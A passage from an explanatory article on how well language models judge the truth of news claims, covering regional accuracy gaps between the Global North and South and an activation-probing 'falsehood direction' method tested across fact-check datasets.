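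| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 551 | 92% | 315 | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 593 | 83% | 576 | 84% |

With Wikipedia, the models' verdicts were as accurate as before, but GPT-4o and Claude gave far fewer of them. An encyclopedia often has nothing on a rumour about a local politician, and the models seem to have treated the lack of information as a reason to answer "unclear". Coelho and colleagues write that Wikipedia widened the gap between the Global North and the Global South. Measured in percentage points, the gap grew from 14 to 29 for Claude and slightly for Llama, but stayed at 19 for GPT-4o.

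When the models received the article each statement came from, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% in every region. For false statements, that article was the fact-check, so this shows only that the models can read a verdict. Still, it suggests that the regional gap comes mainly from missing information and that good local sources could close much of it, though the countries with the largest gaps may also have the fewest fact-checks to supply.

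These were single sentences, whereas a news classifier usually works with whole articles. Articles contain more cues, such as sources and tone, which could make the regional gap smaller, or larger if those cues differ between countries.

### Falsehood directions inside models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of its written answer. Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Fact-Checking* with eleven small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

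They turned each training claim into two prompts. Both asked whether the claim was true or false, but one ended with the answer "true" and the other with "false". At a given layer of the model, the falsehood direction is

v = average activation with the answer "true" − average activation with the answer "false"

To classify a new claim, they fed it to the model without any question and took the activation h at the last token. They calculated how far h lies along the direction v, as h · v ÷ |v|, and passed the result to a small neural network trained on labelled claims. They chose the layer that worked best on validation data and did not change the language model's parameters.

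Each data set supplied 200 claims for training and validation and 100 for testing. On FACTors, which collects claims from 39 fact-checking organisations, Gemma3-4B's accuracy was 79% with this method and 57% with an ordinary prompt. The method beat prompting for all eleven models on FACTors, but its results were mixed on AVeriTeC, another collection of fact-checked claims.

Barcelos and colleagues then applied a direction from one data set to claims from another. Accuracy fell by 5% to 10% between FACTors and LIAR, the collection of American political statements, and by up to 20% from AVeriTeC to FACTors. These losses are relative, so a 20% loss would take a classifier from 75% accuracy to 60%. With only 100 test claims, the smaller losses could easily be due to chance.

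The pattern doesn't suggest that geography was the main problem. Transfer worked fairly well between American political statements and a collection on many subjects, and worst between two collections that cover many subjects. Barcelos and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to AVeriTeC's labels, which depend on web evidence that the claim doesn't contain. A direction inside a model can't supply a fact that was missing from the model's training text, so this method is probably limited by the same gaps in knowledge about African news as prompting.

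Researchers could use the Global-Liar statements to test whether the direction transfers between regions. They could estimate it from the North American statements, apply it to the African ones, and compare the result with that of a direction estimated from other African statements. If both did equally badly, the model would probably lack the relevant information. If only the North American direction did badly, the problem would be poor transfer, which a small local sample might fix.
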